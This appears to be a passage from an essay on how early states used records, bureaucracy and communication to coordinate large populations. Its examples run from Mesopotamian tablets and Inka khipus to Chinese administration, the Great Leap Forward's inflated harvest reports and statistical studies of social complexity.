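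Group size alone can't separate the two explanations. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* uses the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves give way. Other things being equal, larger groups had a higher proportion of hawks and more internal conflict. Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations lead to different expectations:

| What changes | If hierarchy saves communication | If hierarchy rests on force or control of resources |
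|---|---|---|
| More separate parties must agree, but wealth per person stays the same | More hierarchy | Little change |
| Food becomes easier to store and seize, but the number of parties stays the same | Little change | More hierarchy |
| Decisions become more urgent for reasons other than war | More hierarchy | Little change |
| The group finds a faster way to reach agreement | Less hierarchy | Little change |
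| People gain somewhere else to live | Many still stay with their leaders | Many leave |

War is a poor test because it both makes quick decisions valuable and gives leaders weapons, followers and plunder. Perret and colleagues offer whaling as a peaceful example. Inuit on Alaska's northern coast lived in large groups, hunted bowhead whales together and had strong leaders, while smaller groups in the Mackenzie Delta relied more on individual hunting and were less hierarchical. But the Alaskan leaders also owned the hunting equipment and decided how to divide the catch, as the rival explanation would predict.

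Temporary leadership is more informative. Powers and colleagues cite Plains Indian bands that elected a chief when they gathered for the summer buffalo hunt, and the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, among whom leaders emerged when people assembled to eat a stranded whale. If leaders appear when a crowd forms and lose their position when it disperses, the need to coordinate seems to matter. But these leaders also enforced rules, and a scattered population is harder to dominate as well as easier to organise, so they may have lost their position for either reason.

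The model in Johnson's 1978 chapter implies that a ruler with more than six or seven direct subordinates should share power, but Johnson expected rulers to resist. The central government of the Ashanti state in West Africa oversaw at least nine units and faced attempts at secession. In East Africa, the king of Bulamogi dealt with about twelve units and faced frequent revolts by princes. The Yoruba state Johnson described had six units and relatively little internal conflict. However, Johnson chose the cases himself, and people often blamed the revolts in Bulamogi on the king's excessive demands for tribute. If rulers do keep powers that it would be more efficient to share, their interest in power must explain part of a hierarchy's shape, even if the need to coordinate explains why it exists.

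*Energy, hierarchy and the origin of inequality* suggests that hierarchy emerged because it had practical advantages and became so unequal through coercion. Perret and colleagues likewise think that leaders who first gained influence by helping groups decide could later use it to take control of wealth. It is hard to tell from a state's archives how its hierarchy began, because by the time officials kept records, rulers usually had duties to perform and could also punish people who disobeyed.

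## Tablets, seals and knotted cords

The oldest surviving accounts mostly concern grain, animals and workers. A storekeeper who hands out grain to 50 people every day has 1,500 rations to remember after a month. A written account records them all, and it remains if the storekeeper dies or leaves. A messenger can carry it to another city without understanding it, which avoids some control loss. An inspector who wasn't there can compare the account with the grain left in the store. A clerk can add up the accounts from 50 stores and give a ruler one total for the district.

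Storekeepers can write down false amounts, but an inspector can check a false entry against other records years later, which is much harder to do with a spoken lie.

### From tokens to tablets

Mesopotamia, the land around the Tigris and Euphrates rivers, has unusually good evidence of how such records developed. By the late fourth millennium BCE its largest city, Uruk, covered about 200 hectares. Englund's *Accounting in Proto-Cuneiform* puts its estimated population at 40,000 or more. That is within the range where Kohler and colleagues place their turning point, though a single city is a weak test of it.

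People in the region had long closed containers and storeroom doors with wet clay and pressed carved seals into it, so that nobody could open them without breaking the clay. They also had small clay tokens in simple shapes. Shortly before 3300 BCE, officials were enclosing sets of tokens in hollow clay balls and rolling seals over the surface. Anyone who doubted the amount of a delivery could break open the ball and count the tokens.

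Some officials also pressed the tokens into the outside of the ball, so people could see the number without breaking the ball open. These marks made the tokens inside unnecessary, and a flat piece of clay would do. The first such tablets had only numbers and seal impressions. On slightly later ones, scribes added one or two signs for goods such as butter oil, textiles or sheep and goats. Around 3300 BCE, scribes at Uruk began to use proto-cuneiform, which eventually had about 800 signs for goods, offices, people and transactions but did not spell out spoken sentences.

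The dates are less certain than this sequence suggests. Archaeologists found most of Uruk's earliest tablets in rubble that builders had used to level the ground. Seven tablets lay on the floor of a building whose roof timbers date from about 3275 to 3250 BCE, so the tablets are probably from around that time or a little later. The first Egyptian signs and the proto-Elamite script of Iran may be about as old.

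Scholars also disagree about how much of writing came from tokens. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced both the number signs and many signs for goods to tokens. Englund accepts this for the numbers, because the marks that tokens left on clay balls match the number signs on the first tablets. But he thinks the tokens' many shapes were less systematic than she claimed. Researchers have found few plausible matches between tokens and later signs other than numbers. One is a token from inside a clay ball at Uruk that resembles the sign for dairy oil. Many of the small clay objects from much earlier villages may not have been used for accounting.

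Recent comparisons suggest that some of the other signs came from pictures on seals. Seals made before writing was invented show a fringed cloth and a vessel in a net, often in scenes where people carry goods to a building. Similar shapes appear as proto-cuneiform signs in accounts of textiles and oils. The similar settings make these matches more convincing than a resemblance in shape alone, but there are only a handful. Researchers still dispute or cannot identify what more than half of the signs depict.

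### An account from Jemdet Nasr

The value of a number sign on these tablets depended on what the scribe was counting. The same small round mark could mean ten pots of butter oil, about 150 litres of barley or a field of about 6 hectares. For grain, the mark equalled six basic units of about 25 litres each. Englund thinks the basic unit was one labourer's ration for a month. The sign for a thirtieth of this unit regularly appears with a picture of a bowl that held a standard daily ration, and the administrators used an artificial year of twelve 30-day months.

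The simplest tablets record one transaction. CDLI's *MSVO 1, 010 (P005077)*, an entry in an online library of cuneiform texts, translates one from Jemdet Nasr, a smaller town north of Uruk. The front lists 150 units of barley and the title of the person responsible, a "pigsty accountant". The back lists a field of about 60 hectares. The barley may have been seed for the field, but part of the text is still unreadable.

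Scribes combined information from small tablets like this into larger accounts. Englund describes one such account from Jemdet Nasr, catalogued as MSVO 1, 93, whose front is divided into boxes. Each box in the first column records a quantity of a dry product, probably coarse flour or a type of bread, and the amount of grain needed to make it. The second column lists beer, with pictures of jars. A double line separates these entries from a list of animals, butter oil, textiles, processed fish and strings of dried fruit, compiled from different source tablets. Other signs identify the goods as rations, give the period covered and name the place or office that issued the account, which may be Jemdet Nasr itself.

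The totals are on the back of the tablet. The scribe added up the number of products in one box and the grain they required in another. The grand total includes only the grain.

A school exercise with much the same layout, which Englund calls something of a Rosetta stone for these accounts, has clearer arithmetic. Its first five entries are 60 items that each need a fifth of a unit of barley, 120 that need a tenth, 120 that need a fifteenth, 300 that need a twentieth and 600 that need a twenty-fifth. They require 12, 12, 8, 15 and 24 units, or 71 in all. The student then added the other products:

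| Product | Number | Barley per item (units) | Total barley (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five larger dry products | 1,200 | 1/5 to 1/25 | 71 |
| Smallest dry product | 6,000 | 1/30 | 200 |
| Three kinds of beer | 600 jars | about 1/4 to 1/15 | 87.2 |
| Grand total | | | 358.2 |

The total is about 9,000 litres of ground barley. The student also calculated the malt for the beer as three-fifths of the beer's barley, or about 52 units. An official with these figures could tell whether a storehouse had enough barley and malt without knowing anything about baking or brewing.

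Other tablets show how well people could check such accounts. One group from Jemdet Nasr includes both the original entries and the larger account that a scribe compiled from them, and Englund found no gaps between the two. Modern scholars can still find mistakes in the sums 5,000 years later. A tablet connected with an official called Kushim lists the barley and malt needed for various foods and beers, and in one calculation the scribe wrote the sign for 1 instead of the sign for 10. Englund (2024), in *Erlenmeyer archaic*, classes this tablet as a model account. Scribes didn't always aim for exact figures, though. *Unusual Accounting Practices in Archaic Mesopotamian Tablets* describes a malt total of 17.9 that the scribe rounded to 18.

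The matching accounts from Jemdet Nasr list 27 people, probably slaves captured in raids on neighbouring peoples. Another account lists at least 211. Scribes sorted such labourers by sex and age in the same format they used for animals. Officials could therefore count, feed and assign workers who had no reason to share their aims.

### From grain to money

By converting amounts of bread and beer into amounts of barley, clerks could add up different goods in a single unit. Englund thinks such accounts may have given rise to the idea that different goods can have equal value. But he found no clear evidence that the first scribes weighed silver or used it to measure value, as later Babylonians did, so writing seems to have come before money in Mesopotamia.

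Money can work as a record. If 100 people exchange goods and favours without it, they may have to remember who owes what to whom in each of 4,950 pairs. With money, each person needs only a stock of coins or silver, so there are 100 balances instead. A baker can sell bread to a stranger without knowing whether the stranger has repaid past favours, because the coins usually show that somebody accepted the stranger's work or goods in exchange for them, though stolen coins buy just as much bread.

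Kohler and colleagues define money partly by the political authority that guarantees its value, so a seller who accepts it still has to trust that authority. They argue that money matters more in large societies because goods change hands many times there, and small difficulties at each exchange add up. Money lets people trade without knowing each other's history, but a village deciding where to dig a canal still has to reach agreement some other way.

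### Did writing strengthen early states?

In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan looked for the effects of writing in 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran between 3500 and 2900 BCE. They recorded what archaeologists had found at each site for each 50-year interval. They compared how a site changed after it adopted writing with how other sites changed over the same period. This removes the influence of a site's fixed features, such as its location.

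Polities with writing had more and larger government buildings. They were also more likely to have a bureaucracy with several levels, although the evidence for this is indirect. It consists of seals with scenes of authority or administration, and images of a bearded "priest-king", which the researchers took as a sign of a top level of command. The results were much the same when the researchers compared writing with buildings and images from 50 years later, to allow for construction time.

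They detected no effect on coercive capacity, which they measured by fortifications and metal weapons. These measures were more closely linked to the earlier tablets that had only numbers and a few signs for goods. However, walls and weapons indicate how well a polity could fight, but not whether writing helped officials control captive labourers like those in the Jemdet Nasr accounts.

Benati and colleagues are cautious about causation. A polity that already had a strong administration might have been more likely to adopt writing, or some third factor might have encouraged both. They also warn of bias from the choice of sites and what happened to survive. Excavators often concentrate on the monumental centre of a city, where they are likely to find tablets, seals and public buildings together.

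To learn more about causes, the researchers asked which polities adopted writing after Uruk invented it. Uruk was by far the largest polity at the time, so size may have mattered for the invention, but neither size nor closeness to Uruk predicted later adoption. The best predictor was rule by religious elites. After the researchers accounted for this and other possible influences on adoption, the only apparent effect of writing that remained was its link with administrative scenes on seals. They suggest that religious rule may have led to writing, which then strengthened the state. The data would fit equally well if religious rulers had built temples and trained scribes for separate reasons.

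They explain the role of religion by arguing that southern temples organised large numbers of unrelated people, and so had more need of formal records than northern rulers, who relied on relatives and followers with personal obligations to them.

The finding about size may be compatible with the idea that scalar stress led to writing, although it appears to count against it. Johnson counted parties, while Benati and colleagues measured size by the area of a settlement. Rulers of a city of 10,000 people in 20 clans deal with far fewer parties than rulers of a city of 10,000 people who answer to a temple individually. If southern cities were more like the second case, the finding would fit Johnson's theory quite well, but nobody has counted the parties.

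### How the Inka kept accounts on cords

The Inka ruled several million people in the Andes before the Spanish conquest of the 1530s. They kept their accounts on khipus, sets of knotted cords. A typical khipu has a horizontal main cord with many thinner cords hanging from it, most of which record a number.

A knot's position on the cord shows whether it counts units, tens, hundreds or thousands. Units are nearest the loose end, and higher values are closer to the main cord. For tens and above, the maker tied a cluster of simple knots, one for each ten, hundred or thousand. For units from 2 to 9, the maker tied one long knot with that number of turns, and for a single unit, a figure-eight knot. An empty space means zero. To record 352, a maker would tie three simple knots near the top, five lower down and a long knot with two turns near the bottom. The distinct knots for units also show the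 reader where a number ends.

Makers could record numbers and their total on the same khipu. If four cords carry 132, 80, 46 and 94, an extra cord attached to the group may carry their sum, 352. At Puruchuco, near Lima, archaeologists found a set of khipus in which the sums of numbers on some reappear on others, as they would if local accounts were combined into a regional one.

The decimal numbers suited the way the Inka organised labour. The state grouped households into units of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000, with one person responsible for each unit. Above the lowest level, everyone had either two or five direct subordinates, fewer than the average of about six that Johnson found elsewhere. A full unit of 10,000 households would have 1,333 officials and foremen. If the state demanded two workers from every 100 households, the official in charge of 1,000 households could record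 the contribution of each of the ten hundreds on its own cord and the total of 20 on an eleventh. Real communities did not always match these round numbers, so the scheme was partly an ideal.

According to *Stable isotope evidence for the participation of commoners in Inka khipu production* (Hyland, Lee and colleagues, 2025), each community had at least two high-ranking khipu experts, whose records of its population and its labour for the state went to the government. The Inka trained the sons of local elites for this work in Cuzco, the capital. Spanish writers described khipu makers as male officials of high status, and most historians have accepted this.

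Hyland and colleagues tested a khipu from around 1500 whose main cord is made of human hair. The hair probably came from the maker, because people in later Andean villages tied their own hair to a khipu as a kind of signature. The hair was 104 centimetres long, which represents more than eight years of growth. Its chemical composition showed that the person ate mostly tubers and greens, with little meat or maize, as commoners did. An official might have avoided meat, but could hardly have avoided maize, because officials had to drink a lot of maize beer at government ceremonies.

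Some evidence also suggests that women made khipus. The Andean chronicler Guaman Poma wrote that they did, and a woman in her early twenties was buried with khipus at Soniche, on the coast. Her grave goods came from distant parts of the empire, so she was probably not a commoner.

One hair khipu can't show how many commoners could make khipus, and the hair might not be the maker's. Hyland and colleagues also note that this khipu may have had nothing to do with the state. In Archaeology's *A Knotty Problem*, Hyland suggests that it recorded something personal, such as offerings at shrines. The find is therefore better evidence that knowledge of khipus had spread beyond officials than that commoners kept the empire's accounts. If it had spread, villagers might have been able to check officials' labour demands, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

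Khipus were hard for outsiders to check, even though their numbers were clear. Modern researchers can read most of the numbers but seldom know what they refer to. The colours and arrangement of the cords recorded some of this information, and the maker may have had to explain the rest.

### States without writing

The anthropologist Jack Goody argued that a state could exist without writing, but a bureaucratic state could not. Benati and colleagues support the first claim, noting that states arose before writing and that the Inka and the Asante of West Africa built large states without it.

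Whether the Inka are an exception to the second part depends on what counts as writing. They had ranked officials, population counts and labour quotas, so if writing has to represent speech, they seem to have had a bureaucracy without it. Kohler and colleagues count knotted cords as writing, which preserves Goody's claim but weakens it to the idea that a bureaucracy needs lasting records of some kind. This weaker claim also fits Uruk better, because its first scribes could record how much barley an office had received and who would have to account for it, even though they could not write down a sentence.

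## Officials, files and rule over distance

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber described modern administration as a set of offices with fixed responsibilities. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and all keep written files. The officials have specialist training, work full time and follow general rules. Weber considered this arrangement unusual in history. Even in large empires, rulers had often relied on companions or court servants, whose authority was loosely defined and lasted only as long as the task.

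Each of these features reduces what somebody has to know. Suppose a farmer thinks her land tax is too high. If the ruler governs through friends, she has to find out which of them can help her and what they will want in return, whereas if there is a tax office, she only has to find it. The official there doesn't need to know her family, because a rule sets the tax for a field of a given size and quality. Someone who started the job last week can look up what she paid last year. If she appeals, the higher office has to study her case, but not the thousands that nobody disputes. Standard categories help people further away, because once every field belongs to one of five grades, a clerk in the capital can compare two provinces without having seen either.

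Officials are also replaceable, because the duties belong to the office, not the person. In the longer version of his essay, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber recalls that Bismarck, who had made his fellow ministers completely dependent on him, was surprised when they carried on calmly after he resigned. An invading army can replace the top officials and keep the rest at work. So a bureaucracy can coordinate people who feel no loyalty to whoever is in charge.

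This works best when officials live on a salary. Weber noted that rulers who could not pay regularly often let officials keep part of the taxes they collected, and the officials then began to treat their offices as property. *State Formation and Bureaucratization* similarly suggests, using a model, that rulers in China before the first empire could make local administrators join less profitable attacks because the administrators owned no land and the ruler controlled their jobs.

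### Counties and prefectures in China

China had a centralised bureaucracy earlier than other large states, although Weber thought personal rule remained important there. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1912), counties reported to prefectures and prefectures to provinces. The central government appointed county officials, who collected taxes, judged cases and kept order.

*Extending The Reach of State* (Han and Sng, 2026) describes how such offices reported to each other under the Northern Song dynasty (960 to 1127). Local offices had marked boundaries. They registered households and sent revenue figures to the prefecture, which checked them. The prefect appraised every subordinate official yearly, and the deputy did so quarterly. Prefectures regularly drew maps, which the central government combined into maps of the whole empire. A minister could therefore learn roughly what a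 distant county owed without knowing anyone who lived there.

The anthropologist G. W. Skinner found that prefectures in late imperial China had an average span of control of between five and six counties, with individual spans ranging from 1 to 24. As Johnson reports, the wide spans were in prosperous core regions, where the formal administration did little except collect taxes. Other people handled much of the regulation there through political channels outside it, so the wide spans don't show that one prefect could manage everything in 24 counties. Spans were narrow near the edges of the empire, where officials also had to keep order in places that might see fighting. According to *Political Geography of Empire*, the Qing also attached standard labels to local posts, which helped a government with limited power allow for differences between places.

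Skinner also noticed that the number of counties hardly changed over two thousand years. There were about 1,180 under the Han dynasty and 1,360 under the Qing, while the population grew from 60 million in 180 CE to 425 million in 1850. The average county grew from about 51,000 people to more than 300,000. He concluded that the state had done less and less at the local level since the middle of the Tang dynasty (618 to 907). But the number of counties is an imperfect measure of how much the state did, because it doesn't show how many clerks worked in each one.

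Han and Sng found another problem with the count. The Song state listed 1,891 towns under the counties around them, but about 30 percent had centrally appointed officials who collected taxes, provided services such as fire prevention and reported directly to the prefecture. Counting these 560 or so towns as basic units raises the total from about 1,300 to more than 1,800, and raises the average number under each of the little over 300 prefectures from about four to about six. Song prefects also supervised stockades, fords and other small posts, so their real span was wider.

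The Song state got more than 60 percent of its revenue from trade and consumption, and the town officials helped collect it. The Ming and Qing states relied mainly on land taxes and had no permanent officials in more than 95 percent of urban settlements. The steady number of counties therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, what later governments wanted to tax rather than a fixed limit on how many local offices an empire could run.

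### One day's journey from the centre

Travel time may help explain the number of counties too. Many early states consisted of a central town and about 1,500 square kilometres of surrounding land, with neighbouring centres about 40 kilometres apart. On the Susiana Plain in south-western Iran, Johnson found that a centre's administrative control reached about 20 kilometres, the distance a person could walk there and back in a day. He thought the limit probably depended on how hard it was for country people to travel to the centre and take part in its economy.

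Spencer (2014), in *Modeling the Evolution of Bureaucracy*, gives a slightly longer distance, 25 to 30 kilometres, for chiefdoms, in which one hereditary leader rules without specialised officials. A chief has a reason to stay within that distance, because anyone sent to govern a remote district would have nearly all the chief's powers there and could easily rebel. A state can divide these powers, so that one official collects grain and another commands soldiers, and neither can do much alone. Spencer argues that this let states govern land far beyond a day's journey.

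Subordinate centres solve the travel problem if everyone can get to one and back within a day. Such centres did not always develop in time, and Johnson writes that the Susiana state collapsed instead.

Chinese counties were about the right size for officials to be within a day's journey of the people they governed. *An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire* puts the area of the early empire at more than a million square miles, or about 2.6 million square kilometres. Divided among 1,180 counties, that is about 2,200 square kilometres each, the area of a circle with a radius of 26 kilometres. *The Economic Consequences of Political Hierarchy* (2023) gives the median prefecture an area of 11,649 square kilometres, which works out at roughly 2,100 per county if each prefecture had five or six. Real counties varied greatly in size and were not circles. Still, if officials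 had to be that close, the number of counties would depend more on territory than on population, which is what Skinner found.

Running more centres takes more resources. Spencer thinks that early states needed more resources to run than chiefdoms and supported their new officials with what they took from conquered land, which then made further conquest possible. In *On State Formation and Territorial Expansion*, Claessen and Hagesteijn dispute his claim that expansion caused states to form and ask which came first. Spencer answers that each encouraged the other. His evidence includes the region around Monte Albán in Mexico, where settlements of four ranks, a palace and specialised temples appeared between 300 and 100 BC. However, archaeologists often treat four ranks of settlement as a sign of a state, so four ranks and a state appear together partly by definition.

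If Spencer is right, a state that stops expanding still has to pay its officials but gets no new plunder. Weber likewise thought that a lasting bureaucracy needs a steady income, usually from taxes. He expected it to cost the treasury more than administration by unpaid local notables, but to save the public some of the losses caused by delay and imprecision. The cost doesn't have to grow faster than the organisation. Johnson cites research showing that larger modern organisations had more administrators, but usually fewer in proportion to their size. Such figures leave out the time everyone else spends dealing with administrators.

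### Couriers and the size of empires

The Persian empire of the sixth to fourth centuries BC used relays of fresh horses and riders to send messages much faster than people normally travelled. The main road ran from Sardis, in what is now western Turkey, to Susa in Iran. Cornell College's *Ariadne* estimates that the journey took 90 days at about 30 kilometres a day, or about 2,700 kilometres in all. A relayed message may have taken only 7 to 9 days, according to the website History of Information. That would be at least 300 kilometres a day.

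The Greek historian Herodotus praised these couriers, and according to Livius, a website on ancient history, tablets from Persepolis also mention their system of changing horses. On the road from Susa to Persepolis, 23 stages covered 552 kilometres, an average of 24 kilometres each. A message moving at 300 kilometres a day would pass through about 12 of them daily.

Messenger relays let the king in Susa ask the governor in Sardis a question and have an answer in two or three weeks instead of six months. *Connectivity and Communication in the Achaemenid Empire* challenges the common assumption that the empire was too large for good communication, citing the relays and roads. But armies could not travel by relay. If Sardis rebelled, the king might know within nine days, while soldiers marching from Susa would need about three months. So the governor needed troops in Sardis, which also made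 it easier for him to rebel.

In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel fitted the same growth curve to 20 empires. According to a summary of the study, they found that expansion stopped at about 14 days' travel from the capital. In a passage quoted in Pueyo's *How Transportation Technologies Shaped Empires*, they note that Persian couriers could reach the remotest areas in 15 days. But the distance this limit allows depends on who is travelling. In 14 days, a Persian message could travel over 4,000 kilometres, but an ordinary traveller could cover only about 420. Choosing the right kind of travel for each empire could therefore make many different sizes fit. The pattern is interesting, but it is weak evidence that travel time stopped empires from growing.

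### What registers leave out

Couriers can deliver only what someone has recorded. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used "legibility" to mean how easily a government can identify and count people, land and goods. States increased legibility by introducing permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps showing who owned each field.

These methods leave out whatever doesn't fit. Suppose one family farms a field, but its neighbours have the right to graze their animals there after the harvest. A register with one owner for each field cannot record that right. If judges and buyers rely on the register, the neighbours may lose it. *Explaining the emergence of land-use frontiers* points out that clear records of land tenure also make land easier for private investors to understand and acquire, so the records benefit outsiders other than officials.

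Scott's best-known example is German forestry. Officials who wanted a predictable supply of timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones often did worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Local people had used much of this material, but it did not appear in the timber accounts.

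Officials in a capital have to simplify, since nobody there could read a full description of every field. The harm is greatest when officials change the world to fit their categories and no one who notices the damage can get the plan changed. Official categories can also mislead scholars. Skinner missed the Song town administrations because he counted only places with the formal rank of a county, which left out towns that did a county's work without the rank.

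### False harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The government organised farmers into large communes and moved millions of them into industry. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials tried to please Mao by competing to report the largest harvests.

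On 8 June, officials in Henan province reported a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By late September, the record was 64 tons. Reported rice yields rose from 24 tons per hectare in July to about 450 in September, which would be 45 kilograms of rice from every square metre. The provinces' totals for 1958 were less absurd but still very wrong:

| Province | Reported harvest (million tons) | Actual harvest (million tons) | Reported ÷ actual |
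|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 2.0 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| All 22 provinces with figures | 417 | 186 | 2.2 |

Exaggeration can build up as a report rises through a hierarchy. If officials at four levels each added 22 percent, the final figure would be 2.2 times the true one. Unlike control loss among people with the same aims, this distortion has a consistent direction, because the officials all gain from a higher number.

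The central government knew that the reports were inflated. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons. A larger uniform correction could have fixed the national total but not the provincial figures, because provinces exaggerated by different amounts. Dividing every report by 2.2 would still have credited Shandong with over 80 percent more grain than it had, and Jilin with only about half.

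Expecting a surplus, China's government reduced the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The harvest fell by 15 percent that year, but the state took at least 10 percent more grain from farmers than the year before. It also exported about 4.2 million tons more grain than it imported, a record for the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of deaths over the whole famine range from 16.5 to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

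Little contradicted the false reports. The government had closed private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage. Newspapers celebrated record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Regional statistics offices answered to local leaders. A former head of the national statistics bureau recalled advising provincial directors to report whatever their leaders wanted, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them later. Telling the truth was also dangerous. Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign and the inflated figures.

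Fan and colleagues had no direct evidence of what each level of government knew, so they inferred it from where grain went. The central government decided how much grain each province sent elsewhere, and provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to villages. In 1959 and 1960, provincial officials sold more back where the famine was worse. The central government did not systematically take less from the worst-affected provinces until 1961, although it had done so after poor harvests in 1954 and 1956. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine up to two years before the central government understood how bad it was.

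The same pattern could appear if the leaders in Beijing knew but chose not to act. A few reports of shortages reached them in 1959, and they told local officials to find a solution. Some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control. But after news of mass deaths in one district reached Mao in late 1960, he sent his own bodyguards to look at their home villages, which suggests he did not trust what he had heard. Most of the policies changed after Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in his home province in 1961.

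Meng and colleagues put more weight on a procurement system that could not adjust to the current harvest and took larger shares from more productive places. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted after earlier floods, when the central government knew about the losses. Both explanations may be partly right, since inflexible quotas do more harm when they are based on a false harvest figure.

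### What the telegraph and computers changed

The telegraph cut the delay between a capital and its provinces from days or weeks to minutes. It could also give a ruler a second source of information. Weber describes how telegraph officials in Persia bypassed the local authorities and reported provincial events directly to the shah, and how anyone could telegraph a complaint to him. The second source may have mattered as much as the speed, because a governor who lied now risked being contradicted. This source would not have helped if the governor and the telegraph officials had agreed on the same story.

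Weber thought Western states could govern as they did only because they controlled the telegraph, the post and the railways. Railways also let troops respond to news much faster than a Persian army could. But faster communication did not ensure accurate reports. China already had telegraphs and telephones in 1958, and false harvest figures travelled over them as quickly as true ones.

Computers have made records much easier to copy, search and compare. An official can find one person among hundreds of millions in seconds, or check a worker's tax return against the wages the employer reported. This check is useful because the employer and the worker usually have different incentives to misreport. If both gain from hiding the same wages, their records will match but be wrong. With satellite images, Beijing could have estimated the 1958 harvest without relying on local officials, but someone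 would still have had to be willing to tell Mao the result.

Digital registers have the same difficulty with categories as paper ones. A database can hold many more details about a plot of land than a paper register, but it will include the neighbours' grazing rights only if someone asks about them and enters the answer. Weber also observed that officials tend to keep their knowledge secret, which leaves rulers and parliaments as amateurs facing experts, and faster searches don't help anyone who can't see the files.

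## Statistical comparisons of hundreds of societies

China, Persia and the Inka empire are well known partly because they were so large. To learn how many large societies managed without much writing, or how many small ones had it, researchers need a sample that also includes less famous societies.

An international group of scholars founded the Seshat database in 2011. It covers polities from the first farming villages to the eve of industrialisation. To choose the sample, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, 2018) divided the world into ten regions and picked three areas in each: one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each of these 30 areas, they recorded which polity occupied it at 100-year intervals, as far back as 9600 BCE in some places.

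Research assistants coded each polity with help from specialists. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a polity had professional soldiers or courts. The researchers combined 51 variables into nine measures. Four measure scale: population, territory, the population of the largest settlement, and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of text, and money. Turchin and colleagues count 414 societies, but the data contain only 285 different polities, some of which appear more than once.

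None of the nine measures captures integration directly. An empire with six levels of officials gets the same score for hierarchy whether or not the lowest level carries out its orders.

### One scale for nine measures

The nine measures tend to rise together, with pairwise correlations between 0.49 and 0.88. Turchin and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out how much of the variation a single scale could capture.

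The method is easiest to picture with two measures. If a graph plots each society's population against the number of kinds of text it produced, the points form a long cloud that slopes up from small societies with few kinds of text to large ones with many. The first principal component is the line along which the cloud is longest, and a society's score is its position along that line. The second component runs at right angles to the first, and a society scores high on it if it has more kinds of text than its size would suggest. Nine measures give nine components, each capturing less of the variation than the one before.

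The first component captured 77 percent of the variation in the nine measures. To check whether this pattern held across the world, Turchin and colleagues left out one region at a time, used the other regions to estimate how each measure depends on the rest, and then predicted the measures for the polities they had left out. A score of 1 meant the predictions were perfect, and 0 meant they were no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. Scores tended to be lowest in regions with few polities to predict.

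Some of the 77 percent comes from the choice of measures. The total population includes people in the capital, and the hierarchy measure includes the number of settlement ranks in a polity, so these measures were bound to rise together. The sample also ranges from villages to empires, and comparing extremes produces high correlations, as it did among Johnson's 24 societies. A polity of 30,000 people and one of 60,000 could differ greatly in record-keeping without much effect on the overall figure.

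### Size, then records, then size

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) examines what the first component misses. Its example is a set of points that follow a wave across a page. A straight line through the middle captures 98 percent of the variation because the wave is much wider than it is tall, but the line leaves out the ups and downs.

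They reanalysed the same data using the second component as well. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the two components.

| Measure | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Population of largest settlement | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
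| Writing | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Kinds of text | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |

A polity's score on the first component rises with all nine measures. Its score on the second rises with writing, money and texts, and falls with the four measures of scale. A polity with a high score on the second component therefore has a lot of record-keeping and exchange for its size.

Shin and colleagues ordered the polities by their first score and averaged the second scores of polities with similar first scores. This average falls, then rises, then falls again from the simplest polities to the most complex. They concluded that polities mainly grow in size at first, then mainly improve their writing, texts and money, and then mainly grow in size again. They called the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold.

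Upper Egypt around 3600 BCE and Iceland around 1000 CE were both near the Scale Threshold. Iceland had a law-speaker whose ruling that year made everyone accept baptism, but nobody wrote the laws down until more than a century later. Latium, the region around Rome, was near the Information Threshold in about 700 BCE.

Kohler and colleagues translated the turning points into numbers of people by looking at the populations of some example polities near each one:

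| | Scale Threshold | Information Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Population, median | 22,750 | 87,000 |
| Population, mean | about 48,000 | about 300,000 |
| Largest settlement, median | 5,400 | 7,000 |
| Largest settlement, mean | 9,400 | 14,000 |

The figures of 23,000 and 48,000 people, usually given as the bounds of the Scale Threshold, are thus a median and a mean, not the lowest and highest likely values. Individual polities could be well outside this range. The ranges for the largest settlement at the two thresholds overlap, so a polity whose capital had 8,000 people could be at either threshold.

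Societies keep growing between the thresholds, and the median population at the second is almost four times that at the first. But the rate at which record-keeping grows relative to size changes.

### Reasons for doubt

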